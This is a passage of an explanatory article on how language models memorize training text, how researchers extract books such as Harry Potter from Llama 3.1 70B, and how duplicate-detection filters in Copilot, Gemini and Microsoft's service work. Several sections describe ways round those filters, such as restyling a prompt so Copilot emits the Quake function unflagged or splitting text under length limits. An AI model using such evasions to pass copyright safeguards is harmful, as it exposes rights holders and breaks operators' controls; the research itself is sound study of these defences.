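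A model's own output can replace the missing prefixes. If the model correctly continues the opening of a novel, that continuation can serve as the prefix for the next lines, and so on. This only works if the model is nearly certain almost everywhere, since nobody corrects its mistakes. With long prefixes, the probabilities for Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* approach or reach 100% throughout the book, so Cooper and colleagues tried to recover the whole novel.

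They used beam search, a decoding method that looks further ahead than greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step. Suppose the likeliest first token has a probability of 99%, but each of the 49 tokens after it has only 1%. Another first token has a probability of 1%, but each of the 49 tokens after it has 99%. The second path is far more probable, about 0.6% against 10⁻⁹⁸, but greedy decoding never finds it because it takes the first path at the start. Beam search keeps several unfinished continuations at once. At each step it extends all of them, computes the total probability of each result, and keeps only the most probable few. At the end it outputs the most probable one. A memorized passage therefore tends to be kept even where one of its words is not the one the model ranks likeliest. Beam search involves no randomness, so the same set-up should produce the same text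 every time.

The team gave the model a few words from the start of the first chapter. Their program generated a short block of text by beam search, added it to the context and generated the next block. When the context reached its maximum length, the program dropped the oldest text. This soon removed the opening words, and from then on the model was continuing its own output. The program gave it no more text from the story, but did have to help it past the ends of chapters, where it tended to stop.

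After nine attempts, some of them only to set up the code, the team had a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel. They compared the two texts with software that finds the longest run of words they share, then the longest shared runs on either side of it, and so on. The score is the proportion of words in these runs. It was 0.992, which leaves about one word in 125 unmatched. When the software compared whole sentences instead of words, the score was 0.934, because even a small difference in formatting keeps a sentence from matching. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling, but the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

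One difference that looked like an invention came from an older edition of the book. In the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B had Hagrid promise to return a motorbike to its owner, Sirius Black, whereas in the Books3 copy he only says that he had better put the bike away. Editions printed before 2004 have the model's line, which was replaced because it clashed with the plot of the sequels. The model must therefore have learned this sentence from a source other than the Books3 file. This fits the view that the books that models memorize are those with several copies in the training data.

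Cooper and colleagues call the result an extreme case and an existence proof. They ran the same program on Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", which is part of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Given the essay's 19-word first sentence, the model produced 10,039 words of nearly exact text, about the first 68% of the essay. The method failed altogether with *Sandman Slim*. The model named the hero and another character, wrote its own monologue in a similar style, and then began to repeat itself. Even when given the first two pages of the novel, it did not continue with the real text.

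The essay is relevant to the lawsuit against Meta, in which the company's expert could extract no more than 50 tokens from the books of Coates and the other plaintiffs. The court had to rely on the two sides' tests, but a different method extracted some 10,000 words from one of the books at issue. The essay first appeared in *The Atlantic*, so the model may have learned it from the web rather than from the pirated book, but its origin doesn't affect whether someone can extract it.

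### Counting the near-copies

A reader would regard a page with one changed comma as a copy, but the exact test counts it as a failure. In March 2026, Cooper and another group of colleagues proposed a way to include such cases in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They define the near-verbatim extraction risk as the total probability of all continuations that differ from the true suffix by no more than ε tokens:

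p(ε) = sum of Pr(v | prefix) over every continuation v with distance(v, suffix) ≤ ε

The distance can be the number of positions where the tokens differ, or the smallest number of token replacements, insertions or deletions needed to turn one text into the other. When ε is 0, only the exact suffix counts, and the formula gives the ordinary extraction probability.

An example from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much a test for exact matches can miss. Given the same prefix, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 produces the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3%, and two slightly different versions with probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. The chance of getting either the exact suffix or a near-copy is therefore at least 35.8%, two and a half times the chance of getting the exact suffix alone. One of the near-copies is more likely than the exact suffix, so a test with greedy decoding would have recorded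 no memorization.

There are too many near-copies to check each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens. An alternative is to sample many answers and count the near-copies. If each answer has a 1% chance of being a near-copy, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Reliably estimating a 0.1% chance takes about 100,000 samples per passage, which is far too much computation for a whole book.

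Constrained beam search avoids most of this work. It differs from ordinary beam search mainly in that, at each step, it considers only the tokens the chosen decoding rule would allow, in this case the 40 most likely, and uses their probabilities under that rule. It produces a set of probable continuations, each with its exact probability. The tester selects those close enough to the true suffix and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the risk, because near-copies outside the set could only add to it.

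Calculating the bound takes about as much compute as drawing 20 random samples per passage. For another passage from *The Great Gatsby*, with a risk of about 1%, the bound was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, while 20 samples would typically have found nothing. For OLMo 2 32B, which is newer than Llama 3.1, the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57% when near-copies were included. For some passages, the risk rose from zero to more than 85%. A single token that the decoding rule excludes can make the probability of an exact match zero, even if the model has memorized almost all of the rest.

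Cooper and colleagues report that a single beam search often recovers a near-exact version of a passage with p = 0.1%, for which random sampling would take about a thousand attempts on average. The number of random attempts therefore overestimates the effort a determined extractor needs.

### Text placed in front of the prefix

All these tests give the model only a prefix. In practice, a prompt often contains other material, such as instructions or documents retrieved by a search tool. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested whether this extra material makes memorized text harder to extract. They used 50,000 random passages of web text from the Pile and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2). For each passage, they computed the probability of a 32-token suffix after the prefix alone, after a related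 document and the prefix, and after an unrelated document and the prefix.

Most passages that were extractable from the bare prefix stayed extractable when either document was added. Nearly all the passages that changed status were close to the threshold. Adding a document moved some passages above the threshold but more below it, so the total number of extractable passages fell. The added document mattered less with longer prefixes. For Llama 3, replacing the unrelated document with a related one typically cut a passage's probability by about 70% with a 32-token prefix, but only about 4% with a 128-token prefix.

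These results qualify the earlier findings but don't overturn them. The threshold was very low, about one in nine million, well below the one needed to claim convincingly that OLMo 2 32B had memorized text from Wikipedia. Some of the passages that Satvaty and colleagues counted may therefore be predictable rather than memorized, especially borderline ones that context could move above or below the threshold. The models were also small, and the text did not come from books. If the pattern holds for larger models, the surrounding text might determine whether a borderline passage from *Beloved* can be extracted, while most of *Harry Potter* would stay extractable.

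Measured memorization fell substantially in all three models when the researchers put the prefix inside the formatting that marks a user's message, so that the model had to reply to the prefix and not just continue it. The weights were the same in both cases, so a test that uses the chat format will find less memorized text than the model holds, even if the chatbot never refuses.

### No filter on a downloaded model

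Cooper and colleagues did not have to get around any safeguard to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without a company's output filter. Users can also leave out the chat format, supply prefixes of any length and train the model further. A firm that builds a service on Llama may add a filter for its own customers, but that filter does not affect anyone else who has the weights.

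Meta cannot add a filter to copies of Llama 3.1 70B that people have already downloaded. The model-sharing site Hugging Face recorded 105,029 downloads in May 2025 alone, and Cooper and colleagues consider one million since the model's release a conservative guess. Each downloaded model contains the memorized books, whether or not the law regards the model as a copy of them. A developer who wants to keep a book out of an open-weight model has to act before release, for instance by removing duplicates from the training data.

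Cooper and colleagues think it unlikely that many people will pirate novels this way, because there are easier ways to get them. The missing filter also affects people who aren't trying to extract anything. If a million users entered the same memorized prefix, and the model had a 0.1% chance of producing the exact suffix, about a thousand of them would receive it. A company could filter out these accidental copies on its own servers, but nothing would check the text on users' machines unless they had installed a filter themselves.

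## How duplicate-detection filters work and what they miss

A duplicate-detection filter flags an answer when enough of it matches text in the filter's index, whether the model memorized the passage or copied it from the user's request. What the filter misses depends mostly on how much text must match and what the index contains.

### Looking up runs of text

A basic filter works in four steps:

1. Normalize the answer. The software removes differences that should not count, for instance by deleting spaces or turning capitals into small letters.
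2. Cut the answer into overlapping runs of n words or tokens, known as n-grams. With n = 10, the first run covers tokens 1 to 10, the second covers tokens 2 to 11, and so on. A 50-token passage gives 41 runs.
3. Look up each run in the index, which the company built by cutting up existing text in the same way.
4. If a run matches, act. The service can withhold the answer, cut it off, show it with a link to the source, or make the model write something else.

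The filter checks overlapping runs of tokens because a copied sentence can begin anywhere in an answer. But if each run is ten tokens long, a single changed token can fall in as many as ten runs and stop them all from matching. If every tenth token differs from the original, the filter finds no matches, even though 90% of the tokens are the same and in the same order.

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to make the model write something else. The first is to let the model finish, check the result and start again if it matches text in the index. This works badly on strongly memorized text. If the model produces a memorized passage 99% of the time, it takes about 100 attempts on average to get anything else, and with greedy decoding every attempt gives the same text. A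 check that looks only for the complete passage also misses an answer that copies several lines and then departs from the original. The second is to check during decoding, so that the model can never complete a run of text that is in the index.

### Fitting a training set into memory

A filter that runs during decoding has to search an index of the training data before every token, and that data may contain terabytes of text. Ippolito and colleagues made the search practical with a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves.

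A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all initially 0, with k hash functions that each convert a run of text into a position in the row. The same run always gives the same k positions, while different runs give positions scattered as if at random. To add a run, the software sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To look up a run, it reads the bits at that run's positions. If any bit is 0, the run is not in the set. If all are 1, the run is probably in the set, but other runs may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a run it holds, but it sometimes reports a match that does not exist.

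The rate of these false matches is easy to calculate. After N entries, a given bit is still 0 with a probability of about e^(−kN/m). A run that is not in the set produces a false match only if all k of its bits are 1:

false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

A Bloom filter with 10 bits per entry and 7 hash functions has a kN/m of 0.7, so about 50.3% of its bits are 1. Its false-positive rate is therefore about 0.503⁷, or roughly 0.8%. Lowering that rate to 0.1% takes about 14.4 bits per entry and more hash functions.

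Ippolito and colleagues built such a filter for the Pile, which contains about 800 gigabytes of text. Storing every distinct run of ten tokens would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. They kept only the runs that occur at least ten times, because models memorize repeated text most readily, and this reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes. One processor core could do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds. Checking a 50-token answer took about 42 lookups on average, so the delay was negligible.

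A Bloom filter returns only a yes or a no, so to tell users where a passage comes from, a service needs a conventional index that links the passage to its source document.

### Filters in commercial products

The best-documented commercial filter belongs to Copilot, a programming assistant from the code-hosting site GitHub. In June 2022, GitHub let users block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). GitHub soon decided that blocking did not suit everyone and planned to show users where similar code came from.

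Users can now choose whether to block or allow suggestions that match public code. If they block matches, GitHub compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code and withholds the suggestion if there is a match or near match. GitHub does not define a near match. Because the comparison includes surrounding code, even a short suggestion can trigger the filter if it completes a longer copied passage. If users allow matches, Copilot's chat shows the matching snippet with GitHub's record of the file's address and its licence, if known.

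The blocking option does not apply to Copilot's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks on its own, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). The agent keeps matching code and highlights it in the session log, so a user who has chosen to block copies must read the log to find them.

Google's Gemini models can stop in the middle of an answer and give the reason as "RECITATION". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains only that the output "may resemble certain data", and Google Cloud describes the cause as "unauthorized citations". Neither specifies how long a match must be or what text the output is checked against. According to Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works*, the company's programming assistant cites web pages and open-source code when it quotes them "at length", and users can block code that matches a cited source. Google does not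 define "at length".

Microsoft sells a filter, called protected material detection, that other companies can attach to their own products. Shao (2024), of Microsoft, announced its general release in September 2024, both as a separate service and for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. The filter flags a match, and the developer of the product decides whether to block or revise the answer. It covers four kinds of text, for which Microsoft sets different limits:

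| Filter | Length of a match | Text in the index | What follows a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | about 150 characters | public code on GitHub.com | blocks the suggestion or shows its source |
| Gemini | not stated | not stated | stops the answer |
| Gemini Code Assist | "at length" | web pages and open-source code, no details | cites the source; users can block matching code |
| Microsoft, news | over 200 characters | news articles | flags the answer |
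| Microsoft, web content | over 200 characters | pages from WebMD, a health site | flags the answer |
| Microsoft, recipes | 40 characters or more | anecdotes, creative names and descriptions | flags the answer |
| Microsoft, lyrics | over 11 words | songs | flags the answer |
| Microsoft, code | not stated | GitHub code up to April 6, 2023 | flags the answer |

Microsoft's categories don't include books, even though one of the company's examples is a marketing agency that uses the filter to avoid publishing book excerpts.

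Less is known about the filters on ChatGPT and Claude. The ruling in the authors' suit against Anthropic does not describe how Claude's filter detects copies. Microsoft's announcement covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's own service, not ChatGPT. Outsiders can learn what such filters miss only by testing them, as Ahmed and colleagues did with four production chatbots.

### How long a match should be

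A filter that blocks short matches also blocks a lot of harmless text. Ippolito and colleagues measured this by counting how many reference answers in standard language model tests contained a ten-token sequence that their filter would block. A model using this filter could not have produced those answers word for word.

The share was 88.6% for summaries of US congressional bills, where the matching runs included the names of laws, such as the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. It was 99.6% for a set of Russian texts. The model's vocabulary was built for English and splits Russian words into many small tokens, so ten tokens can amount to a few words. The share was only 1.1% for short-answer questions about Wikipedia articles.

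Some of these matches were probably false. Of the summaries of scientific papers, 86.8% contained a match, but only 1.38% of their ten-token runs matched, barely above the filter's false-positive rate of about 1%. At that false-positive rate, a text with 200 runs has an 87% chance of at least one false match. This is a particular problem if one match is enough to block the whole answer. Ippolito and colleagues suggest matching longer runs, lowering the error rate, or leaving out of the filter any text that a model may freely recite, such as legal documents.

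Requiring longer matches solves most of this but lets shorter fragments through. Microsoft's 200-character limit for news is about the length of the 50-token suffix that researchers use to test for extraction. That seems a sensible limit for a single answer, but a filter that checks each answer separately can't detect a user collecting many fragments of the same article, each just under the limit.

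Splitting long answers creates a similar problem. While Microsoft's filter was in preview, *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* listed its default minimum input as 110 characters and its maximum as 1,000. Developers had to split longer answers into pieces, and a copied passage that crossed a split became two shorter passages unless the pieces overlapped.

Length is also a poor guide to whether copying is lawful. A reviewer who quotes 250 characters of an article to criticize it triggers the same match as someone who wants to republish it. Microsoft tries to allow for this in its rules by accepting brief, relevant excerpts and works whose copyright has expired, but comparing text cannot show why the user wants it.

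The filter also cannot determine whether the user already has the text. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, Daniel described an assistant that analyses legal documents uploaded by its users, such as leases, contracts and court reports. Gemini's recitation stop kept interrupting it. In one case, the user had supplied about 255,000 tokens of text, and Gemini stopped after 347 tokens of its answer with a message about resemblance to "existing copyrighted works". The filter may have matched standard legal clauses, which appear in many published texts. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but this kind of error is to be expected when a filter doesn't check where the model got the text.

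A filter can't catch text that is missing from its index, whatever match length it uses. GitHub refreshes Copilot's index every few months and includes only public repositories on its own site. The search may miss new code and code that its owner deleted before the last refresh, and it always misses code published only elsewhere. A model may have been trained on any of this code. Microsoft's filter has no category that covers novels, so a model with no other protection could output a chapter of a memorized novel undetected.

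A filter's index may include a book, but in a different edition from the one the model reproduces. An index built from a recent printing of *Harry Potter* would miss the older line about Hagrid's motorbike that Llama 3.1 70B produced, though it would match the surrounding text.

### A guarantee against exact copies

Ippolito and colleagues designed MemFree to test what a perfect filter could achieve, one that indexes the training data and lets no exact copy through. Each time the model is about to add a token, MemFree checks whether the ten-token run ending in that token is in a Bloom filter built from the training data. If it is, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the decoding procedure chooses another token. Earlier runs have already passed, so MemFree doesn't check them again.

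A Bloom filter never misses an entry, so the output cannot contain any run of ten tokens that the filter holds. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-Neo, a model with 6 billion weights, passages from its training data to complete. The model reproduced more than 12,000 of them exactly without MemFree and four with it. Those four each occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not in the filter.

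The number of near-copies fell much less. Ippolito and colleagues measured them with BLEU, a machine-translation score based on the runs of one to four words that two texts share. A perfect match scores 1, and they counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. In the examples they read, every passage above this threshold was unmistakably memorized, though they warn that the score can overcount or undercount. Even without a filter, counting near-copies as well as exact copies as much as doubled the number of memorized passages.

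MemFree lowered the similarity between the output and the original at every model size, especially for heavily repeated passages. But the average similarity remained around 0.6, and some outputs were still nearly the same as the original. In these cases MemFree changed only a few tokens, for example one after every ten, and the model then returned immediately to the memorized text. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes. The model would misspell a word, alter the punctuation or replace "and" with "&", which a reader would hardly notice.

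MemFree can fail on strongly memorized passages because the model doesn't need every preceding word to continue them. When the filter forbids one token, the remaining context still identifies the passage, and the most probable continuation returns to it. Many of the failures, though not all, were lists of numbers, which are a lesser concern than prose. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the real text by steering the model away from its own mistake.

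The researchers repeated the experiment with Pythia, another family of models trained on the Pile. Pythia produced more near-copies than GPT-Neo, and MemFree was slightly less effective on it.

### When the text changes form

A user can get memorized text past the filter by changing the form in which the model writes it. Ippolito and colleagues tested this on Copilot with the blocking option turned on, using a famous function from the video game *Quake* that quickly computes an inverse square root. When they typed the beginning of the function in its usual form, Copilot stopped before completing it. After they made superficial changes to the style of the request, Copilot wrote out the function in the new style, and the filter did not recognize it.

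Exact matching compares characters or tokens, so it can miss content that a capable model reproduces in a different notation or layout. Normalization undoes the variations that a filter's designers anticipated, but they can't anticipate every variation, and stronger models can produce more of them. Ippolito and colleagues expected designers to have to keep adapting filters to new evasions, and expected this to become harder as models improved.

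Copilot's output also got past the filter when nobody was trying to evade it. The researchers prompted Copilot with the unaltered openings of much-repeated texts from the Pile, and it continued some of them with small errors in spelling, capitalization or spacing. The filter let these through, although GitHub said at the time that it caught near matches and ignored whitespace. GitHub's definition of a near match must have been narrow in 2022. The researchers sent their paper to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it for publication, and GitHub may have widened the definition since.

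The team then asked whether the same weakness would affect models trained mainly on English prose. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM the first 100 words of well-known texts, either unaltered or with one of three simple formatting changes. They then compared the next 50 words each model generated with the original. The test used no filter and measured only whether a model could reproduce memorized text in another format.

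The models could often still produce near-copies when the openings were altered. The older version of GPT-3 produced near-copies of 20 of 100 famous speeches from their unaltered openings, and of 14 with the most successful of the three changes. The newer version went from 12 to 11. For the openings of 77 novels, the older version fell from nine near-copies to three and the newer one from seven to five. One formatting change suppressed nearly all the copying in the older version, so disguising the text can also make extraction harder. The further the form is from the training text, the less likely the model is to reproduce the passage.

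### Catching near-copies

Cooper and colleagues later found that many Wikipedia passages can be extracted from a newer model, OLMo 2 32B, only as near-copies. An exact-match filter could therefore miss these passages too, even if it held all of Wikipedia.

There are far too many near-copies to add to the index, so a fuzzy filter instead looks for many short matches with the same document. If someone changes every tenth token of a passage, no run of ten tokens stays intact, but half the runs of five do. The filter flags an answer when the share of intact runs is high enough. Because short runs are often common phrases, the filter also has to track which document each comes from and whether the matches occur in the same order. A yes-or-no Bloom filter cannot do this, and the search takes more computation. Ippolito and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which has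 long dealt with reordered and reworded text, but they expect a looser definition of copying to produce many false alarms.

Instead of blocking a flagged passage, a service can also have a model paraphrase it and then check the result again. The user still gets an answer, but has to wait for another round of generation, and legitimate quotations are paraphrased too. If the second check looks only for exact matches, it has the same weakness as MemFree, because a rewrite with a few changed words will pass.

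A more radical design dispenses with matching and limits the probability of copying. It needs a second, "clean" model that never trained on the protected book. The main model writes an answer y, and the service computes the probability of that answer under both models, P(y) and Q(y). If P(y) is more than L times Q(y), the service discards the answer and returns one from the clean model. The chance that a user receives any particular text then obeys a simple limit:

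Pr(user receives y) ≤ (L + 1) × Q(y)

The first part of the limit, L × Q(y), covers answers that pass the test, and the second part, Q(y), covers replacements the clean model writes. The same limit applies to any group of texts taken together, so it covers all the near-copies of a passage without anyone listing them.

In the controls for *The Da Vinci Code* and other books, Llama 3.1 70B gave 50-token suffixes from books it had not seen a probability of no more than 10⁻²¹. If the clean model did the same for a suffix and L were one million, a user would need around 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts for a 95% chance of getting that suffix exactly.

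This protection is expensive because the company has to train and run two models. The test also rejects answers in which the main model is simply better. If the main model gives each correct token a probability only 5% higher than the clean model does, the ratio after 500 tokens is about 40 billion, so an ordinary long answer would exceed a limit of one million. Raising L for longer answers avoids this but weakens the guarantee.

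It is also hard to be sure that the second model is clean, and the limit works only to the extent that this model has not memorized the text. Even Phi 4, which never trained on the whole of *Harry Potter*, could complete passages quoted on the web.

### Code that works the same but reads differently

A copy of computer code may share hardly any wording with the original. A programmer can rename the variables, reorder the steps or use a different method and still have a program that does the same thing. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models reproduce training code in this way.

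The researchers tested four open-weight models on up to 5,000 functions from each set of training code, in five programming languages. A function is a self-contained piece of a program. Another language model had selected functions with distinctive logic that an author might want to protect, such as the rules of a particular business. The tested model received a function's first line and some of the code before it, then wrote the rest of the function. An AI coding agent ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted the two versions as equivalent if they behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.

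Two models, like two programmers, may solve the same problem in the same way without copying. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave the same task to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the tested model that had not yet trained on the code in question. They counted a function as memorized only if the tested model reproduced its behaviour and the reference model did not. In one case, OLMo 3 32B wrote a function that shared little text with the original (a BLEU score of 0.26) but matched its behaviour on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's version matched on none.

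Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this test while differing in wording from the original. Near-verbatim copying, measured in the same way, affected 0.3% to 1.0%. The two kinds of copying hardly overlapped, and comparing the text missed more than 90% of the functions that the behavioural test found. The comparison with a reference model is imperfect because some earlier versions had already been trained on part of the code, but that would tend to understate memorization.

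These rates are for functions chosen for their distinctive logic and prompted with the right opening, so they do not measure how much of a programmer's everyday output is copied. But they show that a text filter can miss an entire category of copying even if its index is complete and it tolerates small changes.

Catching such copies with a filter would be difficult. Running both versions of a function took an average of two minutes for Python and five for Rust, far too long for an assistant that suggests code as people type. Meeus and colleagues tried a faster substitute, having a language model read both versions and judge whether they do the same thing. It recognized 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If one generated function in 100 were a copy, the model would correctly flag 68 out of every 10,000 functions and wrongly flag 99. The model would also need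 the original for comparison, which a search based on wording would rarely find.

Functional memorization was more common where the training data contained many functions with similar meaning, even if their wording differed. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing these similar functions before training, which would reduce how much the model memorizes and how much a filter has to catch.

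## How often models copy text in ordinary use

A filter with gaps may still be good enough for people who don't look for them, depending on how often a model copies training text when nobody is trying to make it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability, which is what it reproduces when someone sets out to extract training text, from its propensity, which is what it reproduces when the input has no such purpose. The prefix-suffix test measures capability, because the tester supplies the start of the passage.

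For a filter meant to stop casual copying, propensity matters more. The number of accidental copies that reach users is roughly a product:

copies reaching users = answers × r × m

Here r is the share of answers in which the model copies a passage, and m is the share of those copies that the filter misses. A model could have memorized all of *Harry Potter* and still have an r close to zero if its users ask only for recipes and emails. Someone deliberately trying to extract text can raise both r and m, so their values in ordinary use don't measure how well a filter would work against an attack.

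The two factors are hard to measure separately. Tests on a finished product measure only r × m, because the filter has already removed the copies it recognized. Tests on an open-weight model without a filter measure r for that model, which may behave quite differently from a company's chatbot.

### Letters, tutorials and film reviews

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the kinds of writing people ask chatbots to do. They used 3,696 prompts across 15 tasks, including short stories, satire, tutorials, encyclopedia articles and letters of recommendation. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022. Their main measure was the overlap rate, the share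 of an answer's characters that fall within a run of at least 50 characters found verbatim in this collection. They did not count text the model could have copied from the prompt.

The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older chatbots, taken from two public collections.

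These percentages count matches as short as 50 characters, which is only eight or nine words. Some matches were distinctive and appeared on just a handful of web pages, while others were stock phrases that anybody might write. To see how much memorization contributed, Aerni and colleagues asked each model for news articles about events from before and after its training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so about half of the overlap in news writing arises even when the model cannot have read any report of the event.

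People typically copy less than models by this measure. The researchers collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training ended, and gave the models the same tasks. The median human text of each kind had no 50-character match, while for some models the median share of matching text reached 7.5%. However, the highest overlaps were in human texts. Of 4,388 human film reviews, 135 overlapped with web text by at least 80%, and in 122 of these the reviewer had plagiarized an older review.

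About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Copilot's filter and Microsoft's news filter both check for matches longer than 100 characters, so even with a complete index they would have let through more than 97% of these answers, including most of the short overlaps that contribute to the averages.

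Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Models were especially prone to copying code. The longest copy contained code for six of nine models, although none of the tasks involved programming.

Discouraging copying in the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, cut the average overlap from about 16% to 6% for the Llama 3.1 models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But the models still occasionally reproduced 600 to 700 characters of existing text, and duplicate-detection filters are built to catch copies of that length.

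The study does not measure r cleanly for every model because some safeguards were running. Gemini sometimes returned its recitation error, OpenAI's models sometimes stopped mid-sentence, and the researchers discarded errors and very short answers before measuring. This probably has little effect on an average made up of short phrases, but it could matter for the longest copies, some of which may not have been counted.

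### Five ways to start a model writing

Barmina and colleagues chose three models whose developers had published all the training data, so they could search it directly. Comma, which has 7 billion weights, was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, two-thirds of it on a Danish collection called Dynaword. OLMo 3 32B was trained on Dolma 3, which has about 6 trillion tokens. The researchers checked DFM Decoder against both of its collections, giving four pairs of model and data.

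For each pair, the model wrote 10,000 passages of up to 256 tokens in each of five settings. The researchers first removed any sentence prompt that occurred in the training data, so that no ordinary prompt could act as a prefix by accident. The table shows how often the output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match | Prompts with a long match in at least one of ten outputs |
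|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% | not applicable |
| one common word | 6.5% and 10.9% (two pairs) | not applicable |
| an everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% | 3.3% to 7.2% |
| a sentence from an unseen source close to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% | 10.7% to 16.2% |
| the first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% | 21.1% to 35.9% |

Sentences drew out far less training text than prefixes did. The researchers also measured near-verbatim recall, here the share of a training document's words that the output contains in long, ordered, almost exact blocks. It was 4 to 57 times higher after a training prefix than after a sentence. They express such comparisons as a score:

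propensity score = f_p ÷ (f_p + f_c)

In this formula, f_p is the amount of copying in an ordinary setting and f_c is the amount after a training prefix. A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally in both. For near-verbatim recall, the sentence prompts scored between 0.02 and 0.20. The score is relative, so a model that hardly ever copies can still score 0.5. The score is therefore informative only alongside f_p and f_c.

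The models copied much more when given no prompt. Near-verbatim recall then matched or exceeded the prefix level in three of the four pairs, though only the difference for OLMo 3 was statistically significant. Its recall was 2.5% without a prompt and 0.9% after a prefix, a score of 0.74. In the fourth pair, DFM Decoder mostly wrote Danish without a prompt, so it copied little from its English data. Prompting it with a single English word raised its copying to the prefix level.

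Most of this text was boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues inspected OLMo 3's 100 most complete matches, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. Comma's matches were mostly licences, code and pages built from templates, while DFM Decoder's Danish matches were formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Repetition explains only part of the copying. When the researchers counted only passages that occur once in the training data, Comma still copied in 6.6% of outputs generated without a prompt and 5.1% of those generated from a prefix.

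Ordinary users don't send empty prompts, so the sentence prompts are closer to ordinary use. The gap between sent prompts and prefix prompts probably understates the difference between an ordinary user and a determined extractor, because the prefixes came from random documents, while an extractor would choose a text that the model has memorized well. The model continued a prefix with the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases, and most of the long matches came from documents other than the one that supplied the prefix.

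All three are base models, with no chat training, refusal training or filter. Further training could make a model more or less likely to copy text, as Barmina and colleagues point out, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to a chatbot. Their prompts also leave out requests that name a book or an author without quoting from it, which real users make.

### What GitHub counted in Copilot

The best measurement of r in a real product comes from GitHub (2021), before Copilot had a filter. GitHub examined 453,780 Python suggestions that an early version of Copilot made to employees in an internal trial. Software picked out 473 that shared a run of at least 60 words or symbols, about six lines, with the training code. GitHub then removed repeats, number lists and standard ways of doing common things, which left 41 recitations. That is about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks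 an employee used Copilot for Python.

All 41 passages occurred in at least ten files of the training data, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. One was the text of a common software licence, which appeared about 700,000 times in the training data and which Copilot suggested for an empty file. Recitations were most common when a file was still short and generic. This fits the result for OLMo 3. It also makes the empty prompt more relevant to coding assistants than to chatbots, because programmers do start with blank files.

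In the study, GitHub also estimated that its detection software would raise slightly more than one alert per user per week, and that only about 17% of the alerts would concern a real recitation.

GitHub's later documentation page, *code referencing*, reports that typically under 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. In the 2021 trial, the software flagged about 0.1%. This doesn't show that copying has increased, because the newer filter counts shorter matches and Copilot itself has changed. The rate also depends heavily on context. ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers* quotes GitHub as saying that it almost never sees matches in existing applications, unlike in empty or nearly empty files.

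The current figure counts only the matches the filter detects, so it leaves out any copies the filter misses. For suggestions that appear as people type, GitHub looks up sources only if the programmer accepts the suggestion without changing it.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest sample of ordinary use comes from the *New York Times* lawsuit, in which the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched them for the news publishers' works and found 24 verbatim copies, or about one in 830,000 conversations (0.00012%). By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and the longest copies were 29 and 43 words. A 29-word copy is probably too short for Microsoft's news filter to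 flag.

OpenAI's memorandum of the same title in the book authors' case gives a similar figure. At most 0.00007% of conversations repeated text from the authors' books, typically a few dozen words.

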